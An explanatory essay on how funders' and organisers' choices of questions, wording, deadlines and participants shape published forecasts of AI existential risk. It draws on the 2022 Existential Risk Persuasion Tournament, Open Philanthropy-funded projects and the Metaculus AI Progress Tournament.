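# How funders shape AI risk forecasts through the choice of questions, framings and participants

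## How a funded forecasting exercise is put together

In a forecasting exercise, a group of people estimate the probability of future events, and their estimates are combined, usually into a single number. Many of the figures cited in public debate about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe come from these exercises, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate.

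A funder pays for each exercise, by grant or contract, and an organiser runs it. Some funders write the questions themselves, while others name a subject and leave the organiser to write the questions, recruit the forecasters and publish the results. Either way, the funder or organiser chooses the questions, their wording and the forecasters. These choices can change the published forecast substantially, even if every forecaster answers honestly.

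### Tournaments, question series and expert elicitations

A forecasting tournament is a competition to make the most accurate predictions about specific outcomes. Participants usually work alone or in teams over several rounds, learning how accurate they have been and revising their forecasts, according to *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research, opened a contest between teams of researchers that became a model for much later work. IARPA both funded the contest and wrote the questions, about 100 to 150 a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of people and won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the team's best methods of combining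 their answers landed on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Each year the project moved its most accurate 1% into a group of "superforecasters", a term now used for generalists with a proven record on short-range questions.

A scoring rule encourages forecasters in such a contest to answer honestly. The Good Judgment Project told its forecasters that it would judge them by their Brier scores. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Using a proper rule has no bearing on whether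 the organiser asked a sensible question.

In a platform question series, a website publishes a set of questions under one title and its users answer them until a closing date. Metaculus, the platform that comes up most often in discussions of AI, sells this as a service. According to its page *Launch a Tournament*, the client explains its goals, Metaculus breaks the problem into "focused questions", and the series opens. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Tournaments* page listed a contest named after the investment firm Bridgewater, with 60 questions and $25,000 in prizes. Metaculus calls these series tournaments too, and they award prizes for accuracy. They differ from other tournaments in having open entry, so the organiser has tight control over the questions but very little over who answers them, although Metaculus' *Rules for Competitions* limit each person to one entry and normally bar bots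 from winning prizes.

In an expert elicitation, the organiser chooses respondents for their knowledge of a subject and asks them for probabilities or quantities, often without a contest or a score. Some elicitations are one-off questionnaires, while others question the same panel for years. In economics, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, cites it as a precedent in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The methods are similar, but forecasts of AI risk are much harder to check than forecasts of inflation, because inflation figures are published every month.

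### From a topic to a headline number

All three forms involve the same series of decisions. Most of the examples below come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a combined tournament and expert elicitation that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

The choice of topic comes first and determines what dangers are forecast. IARPA wanted forecasts of geopolitical events, while the 2022 tournament covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity as a whole.

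The next step is to choose the questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for tournaments on existential risk, was paid for by members of the charity Founders Pledge. It describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about next year resolve cleanly but may reveal little about the end of the century, while the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. The paper recommends a mix of both, but somebody still has to decide the proportions and which short-range events to use as warning signs.

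Each question then needs a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for defining the event and deciding whether it has happened. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reproduces one of the tournament's questions in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). It asks for the probability, by each of three deadlines, that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humans within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median answer was 0.25% for 2030, 1.5% for 2050 and 4% for 2100. The 2100 figure is sixteen times the 2030 figure, so a newspaper that quoted only one of them could report a much higher or lower risk depending on the deadline it chose.

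The organiser may also attach conditions to a question. A conditional forecast gives a probability or quantity on the assumption that some other event happens, and is easily mistaken for an estimate of that event's effect. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of asking how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government mandated masks, and how many if it did not. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad. The forecaster has answered both questions honestly, but the difference between the answers would wrongly suggest that the mandate increases deaths. Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to assume instead that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else held equal.

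The organiser then chooses the wording and the response scale. It can ask for a percentage or for odds of 1 in N, and in one survey of the public this choice changed the answers enormously. The organiser must also choose the participant pool, meaning the people it invites, though the people who finish may be a different mix.

Organisers usually combine forecasters' answers by taking the median, the middle value when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 25%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.3%. If the highest answer were 90% instead, the median would still be 1%, but the mean would be 19.3%. Organisers like the median because it resists extreme answers. But it can hide a minority with a very different view, because a median of 1% can come from a group that broadly agrees or from two groups that disagree about almost everything.

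The organiser's last decision is which medians to put in the published summary, for which group and which date. One of them tends to become the headline number that people quote for the whole exercise.

### Pressure on forecasts and influence through design

A funder could try to shape a result by putting pressure on forecasts, either asking forecasters to raise or lower their answers or asking the organiser to alter the figures afterwards. This requires somebody to abandon a view they hold, and a forecaster who refuses can complain about a specific request.

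Influence through design, the subject here, begins before anyone makes a forecast. The funder, or the organiser it pays, chooses the event, the deadline, the scale and the participants, and the forecasters then report exactly what they think. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and the designer has no preferred answer. Every exercise has a design, so these choices influence every published number to some degree, and a proper scoring rule doesn't remove that influence.

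Pressure and design also call for different evidence. Pressure would show up in correspondence or drafts. Measuring the effect of a design requires comparing the number it produced with the number a different, equally defensible design would have produced. A single tournament that asked more than one group several versions of a question allows a partial comparison.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

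The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts. The experts typically worked on these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. There were 59 questions, many with several deadlines, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

Clancy describes four stages. Participants first submitted forecasts alone. Superforecasters and domain experts then joined separate online groups, where they discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, each merged group saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups, and its members could update once more.

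The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due in 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. On some questions, they also paid participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. They offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive rationales and did well at predicting others' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

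These were the final medians for 2100, the last date on the list. Catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000. In the AI rows, the domain experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
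| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (secondary source) |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The 12% deserves less trust than the other figures because it comes from an unofficial summary, You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which gives 3.9% where the institute gives 3%, and 2.31% where the institute gives 2.13%. Karger, one of the organisers, made a similar mistake in his interview when he recalled the medians for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for extinction from all causes.

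The table shows roughly how much a funder's design choices can change a forecast. A funder who asked domain experts about catastrophe from any cause would have received a median of 20%, while one who asked superforecasters about extinction from any cause would have received 1%. Both are genuine medians of forecasts collected in the same months by the same organiser under the same payment rules. Part of the gap comes from the choice of event and the rest from the choice of group. The superforecasters' median was nine times as high for catastrophe as for extinction. The domain experts' median was a little over twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

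Gaps of this size matter to people who use the numbers. Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm if it also speeds up the engineering of dangerous viruses. From the tournament's answers on pathogens, he derived an annual extinction risk about 140 times higher for the domain experts than for the superforecasters. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that science should not be accelerated if the long-run future is worth more than a century of present welfare, while the superforecasters' figures imply this only if the far future is valued enormously. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters but acknowledges that this is a judgment.

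The organisers had hoped that discussion would narrow such gaps. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* described the idea as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge. In practice, the groups' forecasts barely moved. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when any embarrassing feedback was further off. Some participants blamed the format in comments under the institute's announcement. One doubted that asynchronous comment threads suited such complex topics, and another would have preferred teams of three to five to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The discussion format is also a design choice, but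 nobody has rerun the tournament with a different one.

### Why outcomes do not correct the design

In ordinary forecasting, poor scores eventually reveal a bad design, such as an election forecast that recruited the wrong people. A forecast about 2100 can't be scored until 2100. So far 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting deadlines and variants separately, have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch is due in 2030. All 38 were short-range questions, and the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their views on long-term risk. Good short-range scores are therefore little help in choosing between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

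A single rare event cannot show which of two low probabilities was better, even once the outcome is known. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 6% scores 0.0036, a difference too small to matter among dozens of other questions. If humanity does not survive, no forecaster will be left to receive a prize.

The organisers use reciprocal scoring instead. In Karger and colleagues' 2021 version, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. Prizes increase as the squared distance from that median shrinks, and the scores are available within days. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did have answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as forecasters paid on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate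 than a control group with no stake in accuracy. Organisers have to assume that this result carries over to questions about the next eighty years, because no one can run the same check on those.

The method has a known weakness. Its inventors give the example of three forecasters who win only if they all agree. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, all three could answer zero without any effort, and none would gain by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues argue that the problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one careful forecaster is taking part, provided that careful people expect to reach the same answer. That condition is doubtful in a tournament where the two groups were still far apart after months of argument.

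A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic also has a reason to move her answer towards theirs. The inventors respond that people with strong track records will not expect one another to be biased, but those records are for short-range forecasts.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better judges may see less danger, or people near the middle of a group may find the middle easier to guess. The journal article reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried the others were, which is also consistent with the second explanation, but the data cannot show which is right. The score measures how far a participant's predictions were from the forecasts of the people the organiser recruited. If the organiser had recruited a larger share of worried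 experts, the median would have been higher, and some of the forecasters who scored badly would have scored well.

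## How much the funder decides

Most arrangements between a funder and an organiser take one of three forms. With a general grant, the funder supports an organisation, which decides what to work on. With a grant for a named project, the funder agrees to a purpose and a rough plan, and the organiser works out the questions. With a contract for answers, the funder brings its own questions and pays the organiser to find people who can answer them.

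Even a general grant gives the funder some influence, because it helps determine which organisations can afford to run tournaments. A project grant also gives the funder a say over the topic and often the kind of participant, and a contract extends that say to the questions. Three exercises on AI risk from 2022 and 2023 fall at different points on this scale.

### Three exercises on AI risk

The working paper for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thanks the Musk Foundation (Elon Musk's charity) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future. Some secondary pages name Open Philanthropy as the tournament's funder, but the working paper is the better authority because the people who wrote it ran the tournament. The confusion may come from the follow-up project, which Open Philanthropy did fund and which reused some of the same forecasters.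 EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has since announced that it is closing the fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund that will also support forecasting.

According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the tournament's questions were chosen by the research team of its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. That places the tournament near the general-grant end of the scale. However, the team may have heard funders' suggestions before choosing, and a line thanking the funders doesn't show whether either of them proposed a topic or saw a draft. The institute looked for ideas more widely for its later work. In September 2023 it published a post by Morris, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which asked the public for advice on what to do next and named five topics that already interested the institute.

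For the follow-up, Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 project grant for the institute to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI existential risk and find out why. The grant description already called for some superforecasters and some AI specialists. The main work took place in April and May 2023, with eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants.

The group had one fixed question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which annual world output stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below 1 million for at least a million years. For the other questions, participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change people's minds about the fixed question. Every two weeks the institute's staff picked about eleven of the most promising, 33 in all,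 and asked for ten-minute forecasts on each. They then developed the best of these into four questions for more careful work. Fewer than 2% of the ideas got that far, so the institute's team, which by Rosenberg and colleagues' account did the picking, had a good deal of power.

Open Philanthropy staff also referred participants to the concerned group and recommended background reading for the skeptics. In addition, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. An expert from Open Philanthropy and others from DeepMind and a British government research agency took questions from the skeptics in three one-hour sessions. Rosenberg and colleagues thank Karnofsky and Matt Clancy, the Open Philanthropy research fellow, among others, for comments on the report.

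The reading and the sessions had a sensible purpose. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the superforecasters were never properly exposed to the case for AI risk, and the new project was partly a test of that complaint. Open Philanthropy's staff knew the case well and could recommend good statements of it. Any influence this gave the funder over the skeptics' forecasts was very small. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public, which was unrelated to the reading list.

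Open Philanthropy also funded a project to generate questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each which events would change their view of AI risk. The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 questions. The final question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, was again fixed in advance, but the others came from the interviews. A funder with strong views on a subject can therefore pay for questions without writing any, although it still helps choose the subject.

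The superforecaster review is at the contract end of the range. It began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a plan to have superforecasters review a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The report was by Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. FTX collapsed later that year and Open Philanthropy took over the funding, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk”* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave a $231,000 contract for the work to Good Judgment Inc., a company that supplies forecasts by superforecasters. It had already given the company a contract in March 2020.

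Here most of the questions came from the funder's side. Carlsmith's report broke the risk into premises and gave his own probability for each, and the superforecasters were contracted to give theirs. By his account, they filled in nearly the same survey as earlier reviewers of the report. The contract also covered when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive, and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. It is unclear who wrote the exact wording of these extra questions, or how much of the plan the FTX Future Fund had already settled.

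After talking to Good Judgment, Carlsmith also changed a few entries in the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts, and he disclosed the changes. One superforecaster had given two sets of answers under two definitions of the same term, and Carlsmith averaged them. Another had entered 0.01% several times. Carlsmith thought these entries did not match the forecaster's written review, so he replaced them with entries such as "No answer" and "Less than .5%". The edits should not have affected the headline numbers, which came from a later round on Good Judgment's platform. Still, the superforecasters were checking Carlsmith's own estimates, and he worked for the funder, wrote most of the questions and edited part of the data.

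Under this contract, writing the questions was not enough to get the expected answer. The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, and Good Judgment published the result.

Open Philanthropy published a page about this contract, though it says there that it does not typically do so for contractor agreements. Outsiders therefore tend to know less about these agreements than about other funding arrangements, even though the funder makes more of the decisions in them.

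### Whether funders should ask their own questions

In April 2026, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction platform, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute. His figures are rough. A member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, replied that it had not received the millions he attributed to it, and the forecaster explained that he had added up totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets.

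By then the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was already winding down its Forecasting Fund. It announced the decision on 25 February 2026 in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, saying it would still consider the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. According to a commenter on the April post, the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025.

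The author's main complaint was that people build forecasting platforms and run tournaments first, and only then look for a decision that the forecasts might improve. He could name results of other charitable spending, such as hens freed from cages and families lifted out of poverty, but he knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for important questions, but most of it had gone to platforms and software.

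He wanted the funding to stop, but his complaint also supports giving funders a larger role, because an exercise that starts from a funder's actual decision has a user from the beginning. Several commenters drew roughly this conclusion. One said that funders should pay people directly to forecast important questions. This commenter had posted questions on Metaculus because they wanted to know the answers, but the questions usually attracted too few forecasts to be informative. Another thought the money was best spent on questions a funder cared about enough to pay for, because the answers would guide its other grants. The author was unpersuaded and thought that asking three smart people would yield more. A researcher replied that this was itself forecasting, and that averaging even five people's answers brought most of the benefit of a crowd.

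The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who disclosed his interest, added a more technical reason. In the institute's experience, decision-makers often get the most from conditional policy forecasts, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. An organiser can't write a question like that without knowing which safeguards are being considered, and the people choosing between them know this best. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers use forecasts internally, so the person asking the question can also be the one making the decision.

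Writing questions may also be useful in itself. When an employee of the charity Founders Pledge investigated a grant to set up a forecasting practice at an international security think tank, almost everyone interviewed regarded good forecasts as something like a side effect. They valued the process more, because it forced people to state their disagreements and break their reasoning into parts. A funder that leaves the questions to a contractor misses most of this benefit.

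These are good arguments for involving a funder in a forecast meant for its own use. They're weaker when the forecast will be quoted in public, because a funder brings its view of the problem along with its knowledge of its decisions. The $150,000 grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which is easier to justify if the risk is 5% than if it is 0.1%. Nothing suggests that anyone there pressed for a higher number, and the funder got two very different medians from the disagreement project and a low one from the review. The funder's view is more likely to affect which questions get asked. A programme devoted to the dangers of AI has more reason to pay for forecasts of AI killing people than for forecasts of AI preventing a pandemic, so readers may see estimates of the harms without estimates of the benefits.

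One commenter had the impression that AI companies pay the institute for forecasts to use in their safety planning. Such a company needs good forecasts because an accident would be expensive, but it could also release a product sooner if the estimated danger were low.

Organisers also need further grants, so those who get much of their income from one funder have a reason to propose topics it already cares about, even if nobody asks them to. Closing the Forecasting Fund may strengthen this tendency. A commenter welcomed the closure because programmes on particular subjects would now presumably judge forecasting proposals by the same standards as their other grants. This would help ensure that somebody wants the results. But proposals to forecast AI risk would then have to appeal to staff whose job is to reduce that risk, which could push organisers towards the questions those staff would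 have written.

A funder that gets involved may still not use the answers. Carlsmith had superforecasters answer a survey built around his own report, and afterwards said that he had not moved heavily towards their numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. For $231,000, the survey had a modest effect on the person best placed to use the forecast, although other staff at Open Philanthropy may have used it more.

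It is hard to tell whether a forecast improved a decision, even when the decision is known. A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's research on cultured meat, which found it harder to produce than many people had hoped, had probably put millions of dollars to better use by directing them to other animal welfare campaigns. A second commenter doubted that the research had moved opinion in the right direction at all. The critic is reasonable to ask for visible results, but a forecast about the next twenty years can influence a grant long before anyone knows whether it was right.

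### Commissioned forecasts that stay private

As part of his answer to the charge of uselessness, the institute's chief executive said it had informed frontier AI companies' policies on when to scale up their systems, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies. It had also completed commissioned research to guide grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. He said much of the detail had to stay confidential.

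These claims are plausible, and a client has good reason to keep a question secret if it would reveal the client's plans. But nobody outside can check who wrote the questions in these exercises or whether the answers changed anything. These are also probably the exercises where the funder had the most say, because clients seldom commission private research on a subject someone else chose.

The chief executive gave one example that can be partly checked. He said the 2022 tournament "partially inspired" a Coefficient Giving call for proposals on better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. The tournament's forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. Their forecasts also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Both findings suggest a need for harder and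 more relevant tests. The institute had heard from others that the tournament played a role in the call, and the call's public write-up cites the tournament.

A citation is good evidence that the funder's staff had read the results, but weaker evidence that the results changed what they did. Even so, the example suggests that funders can get useful answers from questions they didn't choose. Going by the working paper, Coefficient Giving did not fund the tournament, and the institute's staff chose the questions. The tournament still influenced how Coefficient Giving spent its money. The work that Coefficient Giving did commission may have been more useful, but the public has no way to compare the two.

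Private forecasts can also distort the public record even if every forecaster answers honestly. Suppose five clients commission forecasts of the same AI catastrophe, each with slightly different participants, and the medians are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 12%. The middle estimate of the five is 2%. If the two highest stayed confidential, the middle estimate would be 1%, and if the two lowest did, it would be 5%. There is no evidence that anyone has released AI risk forecasts selectively in this way, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing how many exercises took place.

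An organiser could deal with part of this problem by publishing a list of its paid exercises, naming the client and general subject of each but keeping the answers private. Some clients would refuse even that. The problem will probably grow. The chief executive expects AI to make high-quality forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and describes policy researchers asking the exact question that interests them and uploading confidential documents to inform the answer. A funder that can put fifty versions of a question to an AI in an afternoon can quote the one it finds most convincing without anyone else knowing about the others.

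### Dividing the work

Bodies that rely on expert judgment for regulation faced these problems long before AI risk forecasters did. One response is to divide the decisions among different people, as the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, recommended in its 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation. Requests for its assessments often come from the European Commission. A working group of scientists carries out the assessment and identifies the quantity missing from the available data, such as how fast a plant disease would spread. A steering group then turns this into a precise question, selects the experts and chooses how to question them. An elicitation group runs the sessions and records the answers.

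This division doesn't guarantee independence, because the authority pays for all the work and can supply people for more than one group. But it does leave a written record of who made each decision and why. It also makes it harder for the person who wants the number to choose the experts, or for an expert to rewrite the question.

As far as the published accounts show, none of the three AI exercises followed this plan, although each kept some of the roles separate. The table lists who filled each role.

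| Role | 2022 tournament | AI risk disagreement project | Superforecaster review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Musk Foundation and Long-Term Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, after FTX's collapse |
| Framing the questions | Institute's research team | Institute, with shorter-range ideas from participants | Mostly Open Philanthropy's analyst |
| Choosing forecasters | Institute | Institute, partly on the funder's recommendations | Good Judgment |
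| Collecting forecasts | Institute | Institute | Good Judgment |
| Presenting results | Institute | Institute, with comments from funder staff | Good Judgment, with some spreadsheet edits by the analyst |

The 2022 tournament had the clearest separation between the funders and everyone else. But one institute framed the questions, recruited the forecasters, ran the debates and wrote up the results. Under the food authority's guidance, a separate group would come between the people doing the first two jobs and those running the sessions. Keeping the funder at a distance doesn't solve this, because an organiser has its own views about which questions matter and which people are worth asking.

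Open Philanthropy helped find the participants for the disagreement project but stayed out of its short-range questions. For the review, it supplied most of the questions but left Good Judgment to find forecasters from its own pool. Readers judging the forecasts should therefore consider which roles the funder took on, as well as whether it paid by grant or by contract. A project grant can give a funder more say over the participants than a contract does, and the choice of participants can change the median forecast greatly.

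Open Philanthropy could have handed Carlsmith's report to an outside group and asked it to write the review's questions from scratch. That group might have defined the catastrophe differently or divided the argument at other points. The result would have been easier to defend as an independent estimate of the risk, but harder for Carlsmith to compare with his own probabilities, premise by premise, which was his main reason for involving the superforecasters.

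## Choosing which questions are asked

A funder commissioning forecasts about AI can choose from thousands of possible questions, on topics such as test scores, computing power, spending, laws and accidents. Forecasters may be too cautious about some topics and too excitable about others, so the choice of questions can determine whether a group looks well informed or badly out of touch. The effect is easy to see in a set of questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019.

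### Open Philanthropy's 2019 questions on AI progress

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament had 111 questions, with prize money for accuracy and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the forecasts for bias. Open Philanthropy published the analysis, but Prieto gave the conclusions as his own and noted that nobody else had vetted them thoroughly.

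The questions fell into four categories. Benchmark questions were about the best result an AI system would achieve on a standard test. Compute questions were about how much computing power a dollar would buy, or the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Publication questions were about how many papers would appear in a branch of machine learning before a given date. Economic questions were about figures such as the stock market value of technology companies.

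On numerical questions like these, Metaculus users each give a probability distribution over the possible values, and the site combines these into one. Prieto checked where the true value fell in the combined distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, true values fall in the upper half about as often as in the lower half. He reversed the questions about tests on which a lower number means a better system, so that a value in the upper half always meant AI had progressed faster than forecasters expected.

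Prieto found no evidence of bias when he pooled all the questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Within individual categories, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also overestimated the economic figures, but by little enough that it could have been chance.

Suppose two funders had each paid for part of this list. A charity worried about dangerous AI abilities commissions twenty benchmark questions, and a science ministry planning its computing budget commissions twenty questions on computing power and publications. Both put their questions to the same forecasters, who answer honestly. Suppose AI then moves faster than the median forecast on 70% of the benchmark questions and 30% of the others. These percentages are invented, but they match the direction of Prieto's findings.

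The charity finds that AI beat the forecast on 14 of its 20 questions and concludes that forecasters are too cautious. The ministry finds that AI did so on only 6 of its 20 and concludes that they are too easily excited. Someone who combined the two lists would count 20 out of 40 and conclude that the forecasters had no bias. If the same forecasters had also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe, the charity would have reason to think their estimate too low, and the ministry to think it too high.

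Prieto doubted that all the categories were equally good measures of AI progress. The 500 fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest don't contain the graphics processors on which most AI runs. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. These are good reasons to give more weight to the benchmark questions, and anyone who did so would conclude that forecasters had been too cautious. But the reasons would be more convincing if someone had given them before the answers were known, because dropping a category afterwards also changes the verdict. Most of the forecasts were settled before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and forecasters may have made different mistakes since then.

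### The 2022 questions that already have answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered more subjects. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known answers, and these concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In the table, the AI figures are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes, and the climate technology figures are each group's median forecasts.

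| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | Higher than expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Higher than expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | Higher than expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
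| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, but an organiser who had asked only some of them could have reported that either group was better. On the four AI questions, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. On both climate questions, the superforecasters' medians were closer to the truth.

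The mix of questions also affected how well participants did against simple forecasting rules. Individual participants failed to beat rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for AI benchmarks, so participants would probably have beaten that rule in a tournament with only benchmark questions.

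Disasters that don't happen also do little to separate alarmed forecasters from calm ones. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.5% chance and another gives it 3%, their Brier scores differ by only 0.000875 when it doesn't happen. On the Olympiad question, a forecaster who gave the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.955 and one who gave the experts' 8.6% would score 0.835, a gap about 136 times as large. If people use accuracy on early questions to decide whom to believe, a few AI milestones can outweigh more than a hundred disasters that didn't happen.

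Only some kinds of question can resolve early. Test scores become public within months, but nobody publishes an annual figure for how well AI developers control their systems. Early results therefore mostly show how well forecasters predict what is easy to measure. The tournament's next set of questions, due to resolve in 2030, includes some closer to the dispute about risk, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Other questions cover American spending on computer research and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work.

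### Value of information

Organisers can't measure accuracy until questions resolve, so they need another way to choose which ones to ask. The most developed method is to estimate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view on a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method in their project with the skeptical and concerned groups, where the larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They call a shorter-range question a crux if its answer might change someone's view on the larger one.

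The calculation starts with a forecaster's probability p for the catastrophe. She then gives a probability q that the event in the shorter-range question will happen, and a probability p₁ for the catastrophe if it does. Her probability if the event does not happen, p₀, follows from these, because her present view has to equal the average of her two possible later views:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

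In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and she would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it did. If it didn't, she would raise her forecast to p₀ = (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8, or 29.7%.

The next step is to measure the size of each change. Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a forecast that moves from p to x, it is:

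D(x, p) = x × log(x/p) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

The value of information (VOI) is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each one is:

VOI = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. In the example, the fall to 6.2% gives 0.178 bits and the rise to 29.7% gives 0.008 bits. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits.

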